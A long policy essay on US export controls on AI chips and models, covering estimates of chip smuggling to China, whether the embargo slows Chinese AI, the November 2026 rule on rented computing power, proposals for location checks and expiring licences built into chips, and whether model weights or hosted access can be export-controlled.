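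The researchers then modeled the two smuggling routes. For each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, a computer drew a random value from a plausible range. Repeating this many times produced estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, ranging from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI published the newest of these estimates in April 2026, covering smuggling up to the end of 2025. It calculated the total in two ways, one based on chips that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply, and the other on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate market and reach a user in China, so the two results should roughly agree.

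The first calculation depends mostly on how much smuggling goes undetected. The alleged cases add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. If half of these reached China, and investigators and journalists found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be about 560,000. It would be 1.4 million if they found a tenth, and 175,000 if they found four-fifths.

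Epoch AI's full calculation is more elaborate but gives similar numbers, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch based its central guess for the detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its calculation from the sellers' side gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two gives an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

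The table compares this with the CNAS estimate, which an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk extended to 2025. The ranges are in brackets.

| | CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years, in H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

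The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model in its seller-side calculation. An error in CNAS's assumptions about Chinese sellers could therefore affect all three.

Nearly nine-tenths of the total in Epoch AI's list of cases also comes from two that no court has decided, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch AI treated these as separate supply chains in April. Prosecutors have since alleged that the Super Micro defendants also bought servers for Megaspeed, so some chips might be counted in both figures.

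No comparable estimate covers 2026. Epoch AI thought that breaking up several large operations might have reduced smuggling, and that looser rules on legal sales might have weakened the incentive to smuggle.

### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's figures imply that, by the end of 2025, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own factories. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to nearly 1.9 million, or between 8 and 9 per cent of the world's stock. The smuggled chips together had about as much computing power as one American laboratory, xAI.

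How much time did smuggling save Chinese developers? Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A developer with a third of its rival's computing power would then reach the same capability one year later. On that assumption, the extra chips would have been worth roughly the following:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Smuggled share | Time saved |
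|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19 per cent | 2 months |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35 per cent | 5 months |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57 per cent | 9 months |

The last column is only an illustration. Chinese companies can't pool all their chips to train one model, and they need many of them to serve customers. Smuggling could have helped one well-supplied laboratory much more than average.

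The embargo's effect depends on how many chips China would have had without it, which nobody knows. On the same assumptions, the embargo sets Chinese developers back a year if China would otherwise have had three times as many chips, and about four months if it would have had 1.5 times as many. The gap in computing power between China and the United States does not measure this effect, because China might have trailed anyway, given how heavily American cloud companies invest.

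By late 2026, China's own government was also holding back supply. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. US policy can't explain the part of the gap those chips would have closed.

### What the gap between models can show

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, a smaller gap than the difference in computing power might suggest. The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether the embargo has worked, because Chinese developers might have drawn level without the embargo, and because money, data and staff also affect how good a model is.

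Chinese laboratories can also make up for a shortage of chips by renting computing power abroad or by training on Claude's answers. Anthropic accuses seven of them of training on Claude's answers. Both methods narrow the gap between Chinese and American models even if the embargo keeps every chip out of China. Chips bought before the controls also keep working for years, so a comparison made soon after a new restriction will understate its effect.

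Developers' choice of chips is more informative. CNAS examined 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. The sample leaves out models whose makers did not disclose their hardware, and it predates the latest Chinese chips. The finding still suggests that developers preferred American chips even when they were hard to get, and that Chinese chips were not yet a full replacement.

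Founders of Chinese technology companies have said that export controls hold them back more than a lack of money or engineers, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a paper by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls. Founders may have reasons to stress the chip shortage, since it excuses slow progress and helps them ask their government for support. But what their companies pay also suggests that the controls are holding them back.

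Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20, the slower chip designed to comply with the rules, and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $80,000 each. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Smugglers may charge up to twice that, which would still be less than half the H20's price for the same computing power. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because buyers also wanted its fast memory. Even so, the embargo seems to have made legal computing power much more expensive and given buyers a strong reason to break the law.

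### Does the embargo delay China or speed up its substitutes?

FDD argues that a leaky embargo can still work, because its purpose is to slow China down and raise its costs. Chinese chips have slower memory, weaker connections and less mature software, so a company that relies on them needs more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to do the same work. FDD considers the black market a sign that the controls are working, since nobody would pay smugglers for chips that were freely available.

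A black market shows that buyers want more chips than they can get legally, but it doesn't show how much the embargo reduces the total number they get. FDD argues that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, which are of little use for training a large model. That argument was more convincing when FDD published it in September 2025 than after prosecutors alleged a $2.5 billion scheme. The evidence on prices is also mixed. In September 2024, a Financial Times headline cited by CNAS said that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

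ITIF, the think tank that opposes broad chip bans, thinks the embargo speeds up China's own chip industry. Its main example is Huawei, whose Ascend 910 chip was made by TSMC in Taiwan in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there, the 910B. In May 2025 ITIF expected the next two versions to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 per cent of the cost. It also reported that SMIC was close to producing five-nanometre chips, though TSMC was already moving to two-nanometre chips.

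The same history also supports the view that the embargo delayed Huawei. Huawei took about three years to improve slightly on its 910 chip, and Nvidia released the H100 in 2022. If ITIF's forecast was right, Huawei caught up with the H100 at least three years after its release, when Nvidia was already selling the much faster B200.

China also has to make enough chips, as well as good ones. The estimate that Tang and Tran cite implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Some of the earlier growth in Huawei's supply came from outside China. CNAS counts Ascend chips made by TSMC among China's sources of computing power, and US officials were investigating whether TSMC had broken the rules by making them.

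FDD replies to ITIF that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the chip embargo. ITIF's own figures support this. The Chinese government set up an investment fund of 139 billion yuan for the chip industry in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019. But the fund it set up in 2024 was far larger, at 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). China would have built a chip industry anyway, and the embargo may well have led it to spend more.

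The embargo also gives Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. A cloud company that can get Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's software, so without the embargo Huawei would have fewer customers to help it find and fix the problems. This is probably the strongest part of ITIF's case, because Huawei can't easily get that experience just by spending money.

Nvidia has made a similar argument and has an obvious interest in it. Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". The controls also cost Nvidia money, including a $5.5 billion charge for the H20, and ITIF warns that chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next designs. FDD notes that investors still valued Nvidia at about $4 trillion. That valuation makes it hard to believe that the company can't afford research, but it doesn't show how much more Nvidia would have earned in China.

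Some opponents of the embargo hope that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. FDD predicted that Beijing would not allow this, and the H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest it was right. But those chips also weaken FDD's own case, because if Beijing can turn away that many, it either finds the shortage less serious than FDD believes or is willing to accept a delay to help its own industry. If it is willing to accept a delay, a US ban and a US offer to sell might have much the same result.

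The two think tanks agree on manufacturing equipment. ITIF praises the controls on advanced chipmaking machines as far more effective than a ban on the chips themselves, and FDD treats the lack of these machines as one of China's main obstacles.

### Does hardware still decide who leads?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, questions both sides' assumption that chips are the decisive constraint on AI. It argues that they no longer are, because developers can get more out of the chips they have. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower cost than its American rivals by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. Chatham House concedes that the embargo limits Chinese companies' computing power, but thinks they are adapting.

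FDD explains DeepSeek differently, saying its main models relied on Nvidia chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad. Both explanations could be true, since a company can use its chips efficiently and still depend on them. If DeepSeek did rely on older American chips, its success is weak evidence of how a laboratory would manage with only Chinese ones.

More efficient methods also help the side with more chips. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, and a new method doubles what each chip can do. Both can do twice as much, but the first still has ten times the computing power of the second. The embargo would therefore still hold back a developer under it that wants to build the best model in the world.

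The embargo can stop working, however, against someone who only needs a model that is good enough for a particular task. If that task once took 15,000 chips and now takes 7,500, the smaller developer can do it despite the embargo. Chatham House's argument is therefore strongest for dangerous uses that don't require the most advanced model, such as ordinary hacking, and weakest for the race to build the most advanced model.

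Chatham House also argues that countries gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model first. Smaller models can spread through an economy without the most advanced chips. But serving even a small model to millions of people takes a great deal of computing power, so a chip shortage could slow adoption too.

It recommends combining limits on the computing power available for training, checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask and how often. Getting around all three would be harder than getting around one, but not necessarily three times as hard, because a network of shell companies that can buy servers under false names can probably also open cloud accounts under them.

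## Can computing power be withdrawn after a chip has been sold?

An export ban leaves a buyer's existing chips working, but there are two ways to keep some control over a chip after it leaves the country. A data centre can own the chip and rent out its computing power, so that it can cut the user off, or the manufacturer can build a control into the chip. Renting out computing power is an ordinary business, and the US government has regulated part of it since November 2026. Built-in controls are mostly still proposals, although Nvidia has demonstrated software that estimates where a chip is.

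### Tenants and owners

A customer who rents chips uses them through a login. The data centre's software assigns the customer's work to machines, and the operator can end the arrangement by cancelling the login and giving the machines to somebody else. A customer who owns chips runs them in their own building, with their own electricity and copy of the software. Nvidia can refuse that owner repairs and updates, which matters over several years, but it says it cannot switch the chips off.

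A developer that loses access to rented chips keeps any work it has copied elsewhere. Developers save the state of a model at regular intervals during training so that they don't lose all their progress in a crash. Suppose a developer needs 5,000 chips for 100 days, and the data centre ends the contract on day 60. If the developer has a recent copy elsewhere, it can finish training with another 5,000 chips for 40 days, or 1,000 chips for 200 days. Ending the contract on day 95 would achieve very little, because only five days of training on 5,000 chips would remain.

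The US government can't directly cut off a user's access to a data centre in Malaysia. It has to persuade or compel the operator to do it, and for years it did not try. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them abroad, as long as the data centre's owner was allowed to have them.

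### What a data centre would have to find out

Suppose a Singaporean company asks to rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, they would cost about $22 million a year. The company register lists two directors and a parent company in the British Virgin Islands. If the operator wants to keep out Chinese-owned tenants, it has to find out who ultimately owns the company, and the register entry may not be enough to establish that.

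The size of the bill is a useful clue, since a company with two directors and no products has no obvious need for $22 million of computing power. But the company may be a reseller, which is legal. The operator then has to ask who the reseller's customers are, how much computing power each of them uses, and whether the same customer has rented chips from other resellers.

Finding out what the tenant does with the chips is even harder. The operator can see how many chips a job uses, how long it runs, how much electricity it draws and how much data the chips exchange. A job that keeps 1,000 chips busy for six weeks, constantly exchanging data, is probably training a model, but the operator can't tell from this whether the model will write poetry or find software flaws. Some newer chips can also encrypt a customer's data while processing it, which appeals to hospitals and banks but hides the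 work even from the operator.

A data centre operator can keep checking its customers, which gives it a large advantage over a chip seller that sees the buyer only once, before delivery. The operator sees logins and payments every month, and if every login starts coming from Beijing, it can ask questions or stop the service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argued for this reason that cloud companies could keep records and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models.

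### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Under the new rule (15 C.F.R. 744.24), anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power to a barred company. As with chip sales, a barred company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The licence requirement applies to the chips. The rule does not ban renting computing power to Chinese companies, and it leaves part of the 2009 position in place.

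The export regulations define "knowledge" more widely than ordinary speech does, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate failure to look. An exporter that ships 2,000 chips to a new data centre whose only announced tenant is a Chinese cloud company can't avoid the rule by leaving the tenant out of the paperwork. But an exporter that checks properly and is still deceived by a convincing shell company does not have knowledge and has not broken this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. It probably won't be clear how much checking is enough until BIS penalises a company for doing too little.

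The rule applies to chips after their sale if their use changes. Under US export law, a change in an item's use counts as a transfer within a country, even if nobody moves the item. A data centre in Thailand that bought chips to serve Thai banks would need a licence to rent them to a Chinese AI laboratory two years later. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the present owner took no part in the original export, so buying the chips second-hand does not avoid the requirement. An operator also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

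Data centres that already had such tenants when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is a milder threat than a fine. It may reflect a legal difficulty, because an operator that keeps an existing tenant isn't exporting or transferring anything new. The threat is serious for an operator that needs Nvidia's next chips to expand, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

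BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exception spares much harmless business but makes the rule harder to enforce, because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. A company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds both, and a data centre operator would have trouble noticing if the company used some recommender chips for language models at night.

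The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian university would need for one rack of H200s. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the US export system for governments that tolerate evasion.

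### What fits under 12 million TPP

A barred company can use about 760 H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800, in one data centre before reaching the rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. For Nvidia's faster B200, with a TPP of 36,000, the limit is 333 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers was more than twice as large and reset each calendar year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The new limit applies to everything a tenant can use at the data centre.

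The table shows roughly what a tenant could do with 760 H100s if each completes 400 trillion useful operations a second. The DeepSeek figure is based on the chip time the company reported for its final training run. That run used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s.

| Training run | Size | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million chip-hours | 5 months |
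| A model needing 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | About 10 years |

The threshold therefore looks about right for stopping barred companies from training the largest models on rented chips. It does much less to stop a company that needs only a model like DeepSeek-V3, which startled American investors in early 2025. The times in the table leave out failed experiments, which can use more computing power than the final run, so developing a model would take somewhat longer than the table suggests.

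A tenant could also rent 750 H100s in each of ten places. BIS anticipated the simplest version of this by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with five buildings in Johor that work as one system has to count all five together. The firm suggests that such operators consider keeping the machines for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

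The definition fits one operator with several sites better than one customer renting from several operators. Ten unconnected operators in ten countries don't share resources or balance workloads, and none of them can see the customer's other nine contracts. If the customer connects the sites with its own software, BIS could argue that they have become linked, but each operator could truthfully reply that it did not know.

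Splitting a training run between sites used to be impractical because the chips had to share their results constantly. One set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters fills about 200 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second. If each training step lasts 10 seconds, a site that shares its results after every step spends nearly all its time waiting. But *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that sites can work separately for about 500 steps before they share, with little loss of quality in the fairly small models tested. The site in this example would then send updates every 83 minutes and lose about 3 per cent of its time. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. It is less certain that this works as well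 for the largest models.

Running a finished model is much easier to split across clusters than training one, because each customer's question can be processed independently. A company could serve its users from 20 small, unconnected clusters, each below the threshold. BIS says it wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training, but a determined tenant could run one without crossing the threshold by doing little more than the paperwork for 20 contracts.

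### Moonshot's search for chips

The best early evidence of the rule's effect comes from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which had been looking for computing power abroad for months. In July 2026 the White House's Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He called this a breach of US export rules. Acquiring the servers would have been a breach, but the case is weaker for chips that Moonshot only rented from a Thai company, given what BIS had told the industry in 2009 and 2014.

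By early November Moonshot was asking about chips in Europe. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, pointed out that US law did not then stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted to run models in Europe but also asked about clusters for training.

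BIS announced the rule on 16 November. That week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, $150 million would rent about 4,300 chips for a year, or 1,400 for three years. The Blackwell family includes the B200, and if the chips were B200s, even 1,400 would be four times the threshold. BIS had not yet enforced the rule when the deal ended, and Moonshot or the data centre could have applied for a licence, which BIS has promised to judge case by case.

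Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule is looser than a complete cut-off, because Moonshot can still rent below the threshold and its existing providers have until February to comply. Still, the estimate suggests that chips inside China could not easily replace the rented ones, which fits the other signs that Chinese developers are short of computing power.

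BIS cannot enforce the rule inside China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relayed a Bloomberg report about documents in which Moonshot agrees to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips there. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the servers' owner could cut Moonshot off at any time, but an owner who already holds smuggled chips in China has no reason to do so at BIS's request. BIS can therefore get rented computing power withdrawn only where the data centre would lose something by refusing.

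### Lawyers' objections and the Remote Access Security Act

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". An operator that took a Chinese tenant in 2025 could say with some justification that it had relied on BIS's published opinions. The firm also suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the 132-page rule without the usual prior notice.

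The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have kept some distance from the rule's text. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Officials who did not draft the rule will have to interpret terms such as "linked" for thousands of companies, though the unusual authorship doesn't make the rule any worse.

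The licence requirement also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because it applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by giving BIS power over remote access, wherever the chip is. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. BIS based the November rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the bill would amend. A court could decide that a new tenant does not count as a "transfer" and strike down that part of the rule, and the bill would give the same policy a firmer legal basis.

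### Finding out where a chip is

Neither the rule nor the bill helps once a chip has gone to an owner who ignores American law. Withdrawing computing power from that owner would require a control built into the chip.

Under the simplest proposal, the chip would only report its location. GPS works poorly for this because its signals barely penetrate a data centre and are easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, proposed measuring signal delay instead. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in it at the factory and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

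An inspector can work out the maximum distance between a chip and a server by timing the chip's replies. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after the server's request has come from no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen can't answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 26 milliseconds. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but no change to the software can make it seem nearer.

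Honest owners may still fail the test, because real networks are slower than light in a straight fibre. If a chip is 50 kilometres from a server in Hanoi, the reply should take half a millisecond. If routers add 3 milliseconds, the response time shows only that the chip is within 350 kilometres of the server, a range that includes the Chinese city of Nanning. More servers near the data centre would fix this in most places, but close to the Chinese border an inspector may have to visit.

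The method would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder. A dummy server has no secret key, so it can't sign the number, and nobody can move a key to it from a real server as they can a serial-number sticker. But a chip that stops responding could be in Shenzhen, or it could be broken, in storage, or on a network that its owner has disconnected from the internet for security. Officials can use the check to decide which chips to ask about, but it doesn't stop any chip from working.

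Checking a chip's location is also the part closest to existing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location, partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and had demonstrated it privately. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. Customers would choose whether to install it, mainly to monitor their own machines. A smuggler would not install it, so it would help officials only if they made installation a condition of sale. A missing reply would then at least be grounds for suspicion.

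### A licence that runs out

For computing power to be withdrawn after a sale, the chip would have to stop by itself unless somebody renewed its permission, an approach usually called offline licensing. The chip produces a random number, and the owner sends it to the licence issuer with the chip's identity. The issuer checks its records and returns a signed message that allows, say, 90 days of work. The chip verifies the signature and confirms that the message contains its latest random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. It then starts counting, and slows down or stops when the 90 days are used up. The owner can carry the messages on a memory stick, so the chip never has to be online.

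James Petrie proposed a design for offline licensing in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). Firmware is the basic software that a chip loads when it starts. Petrie argued that a firmware update could be enough to add the design to chips that already reject unsigned firmware, block a return to older versions and have a secure place to store a counter. Based on public documents, the H100 appeared to have all three features. No manufacturer has put the design into AI chips on sale.

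The length of the licence determines how long a thief can use a stolen chip. With 90-day licences, a chip stolen at a random moment has 45 days left on average. The leading model in the earlier example needed 25,000 H100s for about four months, so stolen chips would stop working before the training finished. Seven-day licences would leave a thief with three or four days. But if the issuer's computers then failed for ten days, every legitimate data centre in the world would stop working, including those running hospital systems. Issuers could keep spare computers in several countries, but each would be another place where somebody could steal the signing key.

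A firmware update could do little about chips that have already been smuggled, because the owner has to install it. An owner who learns that the new firmware contains an expiry date will keep the old version. Renewable licences could control only chips built to require them, so they would take several years to cover a large share of the world's computing power.

### Tampering, kill switches and lost sales

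Manufacturers have tried something similar, with discouraging results. In February 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep the cards for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally disabled the limiter, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed it completely from this and later cards. Like the owners of these cards, the owners of smuggled AI chips would have physical possession, plenty of time and a financial reason to try to remove any limits.

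Software attacks are the most dangerous kind because once one person finds a flaw, everyone else can copy the attack. Petrie acknowledged that his design would also be open to physical attacks, but thought they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. However, in October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of hardware to extract secret keys from Intel processors and bypass the protections of Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on them. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a smuggler would have.

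A physical attack on a chip's lock can be expensive and still be worthwhile. Smuggled servers may cost up to about $36,000 per H100-equivalent, while Chinese customers paid about $80,000 for the same computing power in legal H20s. If unlocking a chip cost $5,000, the smuggled price would rise to about $41,000, still about half the legal price. Unlocking would have to cost about $44,000 per chip before smuggling lost its price advantage. Manufacturers can make attacks more expensive by sealing the security circuits so that opening them destroys the chip, but researchers are still working on this for AI processors.

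The other technical objection is that a mechanism for disabling chips puts lawful users at risk, because a criminal or hostile state that steals the authority's key could use it too. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He recalled the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found flaws. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips without conditions, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. It is much weaker against location checks, which don't let anyone disable a chip. Reber distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software that the user controls, and Nvidia's own location software is of the second kind.

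On 31 July 2025, a few days before Reber wrote, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips and may have welcomed a pretext, but the calls in Congress had provided one before any chip had such a feature.

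Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill behind those calls, in May 2025, and House members followed with their own version. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms, and the bill leaves open whether chips should ever be able to shut themselves down. Six months is long enough to deploy software like Nvidia's but far too short to redesign a chip, which normally takes years.

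The risk of losing sales is more serious in countries such as India or Saudi Arabia than in China, where the most advanced chips can't legally be sold anyway. Governments in those countries may not want hospitals and ministries to depend on a permission that Washington can stop renewing, but they might accept it in return for easier licensing. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) that chips with built-in controls could be exempt from some licence requirements. A Malaysian university that now has to apply to BIS for a rack of H200s might well prefer chips that report their location once a week.

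## Can an AI model be placed under export control?

Someone in another country can use an AI model while the model stays on its developer's servers and only text crosses the border. A government that wants to put the model under export control therefore has to decide what the export is. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

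US export law fits a model's weights best. It is a poor fit for access to a hosted model, at least as officials explained the law before 2026. It probably covers some of a model's answers, but nobody can reliably identify those while the model is writing them.

### The weights

The US control list gives each kind of controlled item a classification number. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added 4E091 for the weights of advanced AI models. The "4" stands for computers and the "E" for technology, which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

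The category covered unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, which would take 25,000 H100s about four months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used training computation as a rough measure of ability, and said it would consider better measures if they became available. The total included later fine-tuning but not the collection of training data. The category also covered models trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

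BIS argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything a model can do, so its default was to refuse licences for most countries. But companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could hold the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries if they met security conditions. Most of these companies' foreign employees could also work with the weights without a licence.

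Published weights were exempt. BIS thought the benefits of open models, for example to small research groups and translation companies, outweighed the risks for now. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Closed models less capable than the best published one were also exempt, since there would be no reason to steal them.

The exemptions would have grown as open models improved. Suppose the best published model had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would normally have been exempt, although it was well over the original threshold. A developer could also have trained the published model further without a licence, using up to a quarter of its original training compute, or 10²⁶ operations. The control would have applied only to models between the best open models and the frontier, a gap of some months in late 2026.

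BIS abandoned the category along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and its head told staff not to enforce the rule, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury notes that the announcement was only a press release, so companies had to judge the risk of ignoring a rule that had not been formally repealed. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access deleted 4E091.

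Without the category, unpublished weights no longer have their own classification number, but BIS can still restrict them. Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that an unlisted item of US origin remains subject to controls on dangerous users and uses. For example, BIS could require a licence to send the weights to a foreign military laboratory.

BIS's power over foreigners inside the United States is less clear. BIS says the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, "but not object code". Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that the computer runs. Weights are unreadable numbers that a computer loads, so a company could argue that they resemble object code. Listing them under "E" had settled the matter by classing them as technology. Rozenshtein still considers them technology, and warns that controlling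 them could shut out some of the foreign researchers a developer needs to fix a dangerous model.

Export controls on model weights are easy to enforce in one respect, because only a few companies have weights worth controlling and those companies would apply for licences. A thief would not apply, and stolen weights are easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. A licence requirement can govern where an honest developer stores its models and how well it guards them, and that may be most of its value.

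### Access to the running model

When a customer in Paris queries a model in Virginia, the model's weights, source code and design all stay in Virginia. If the customer is a French tourist in Virginia, nothing crosses a border, and the company has exported something only if it has "released" controlled technology to the tourist.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) gave "release" its own definition in a revision of the export regulations. A foreigner's inspection of an item counts as a release only if it actually reveals technology or source code. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a legal summary from the time, states that "mere theoretical or potential access" is not enough. For example, a foreign engineer does not learn how to build a machine by walking past it in an American factory.

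Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this test to hosted models. The user sees an answer and learns nothing directly about the weights or the code, so calling the exchange a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". The essay adds that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and a hosted model works much the same way.

The government can reply that access is effectively a transfer, because distillation lets users copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on a huge scale, so it would be awkward for the company to argue the opposite.

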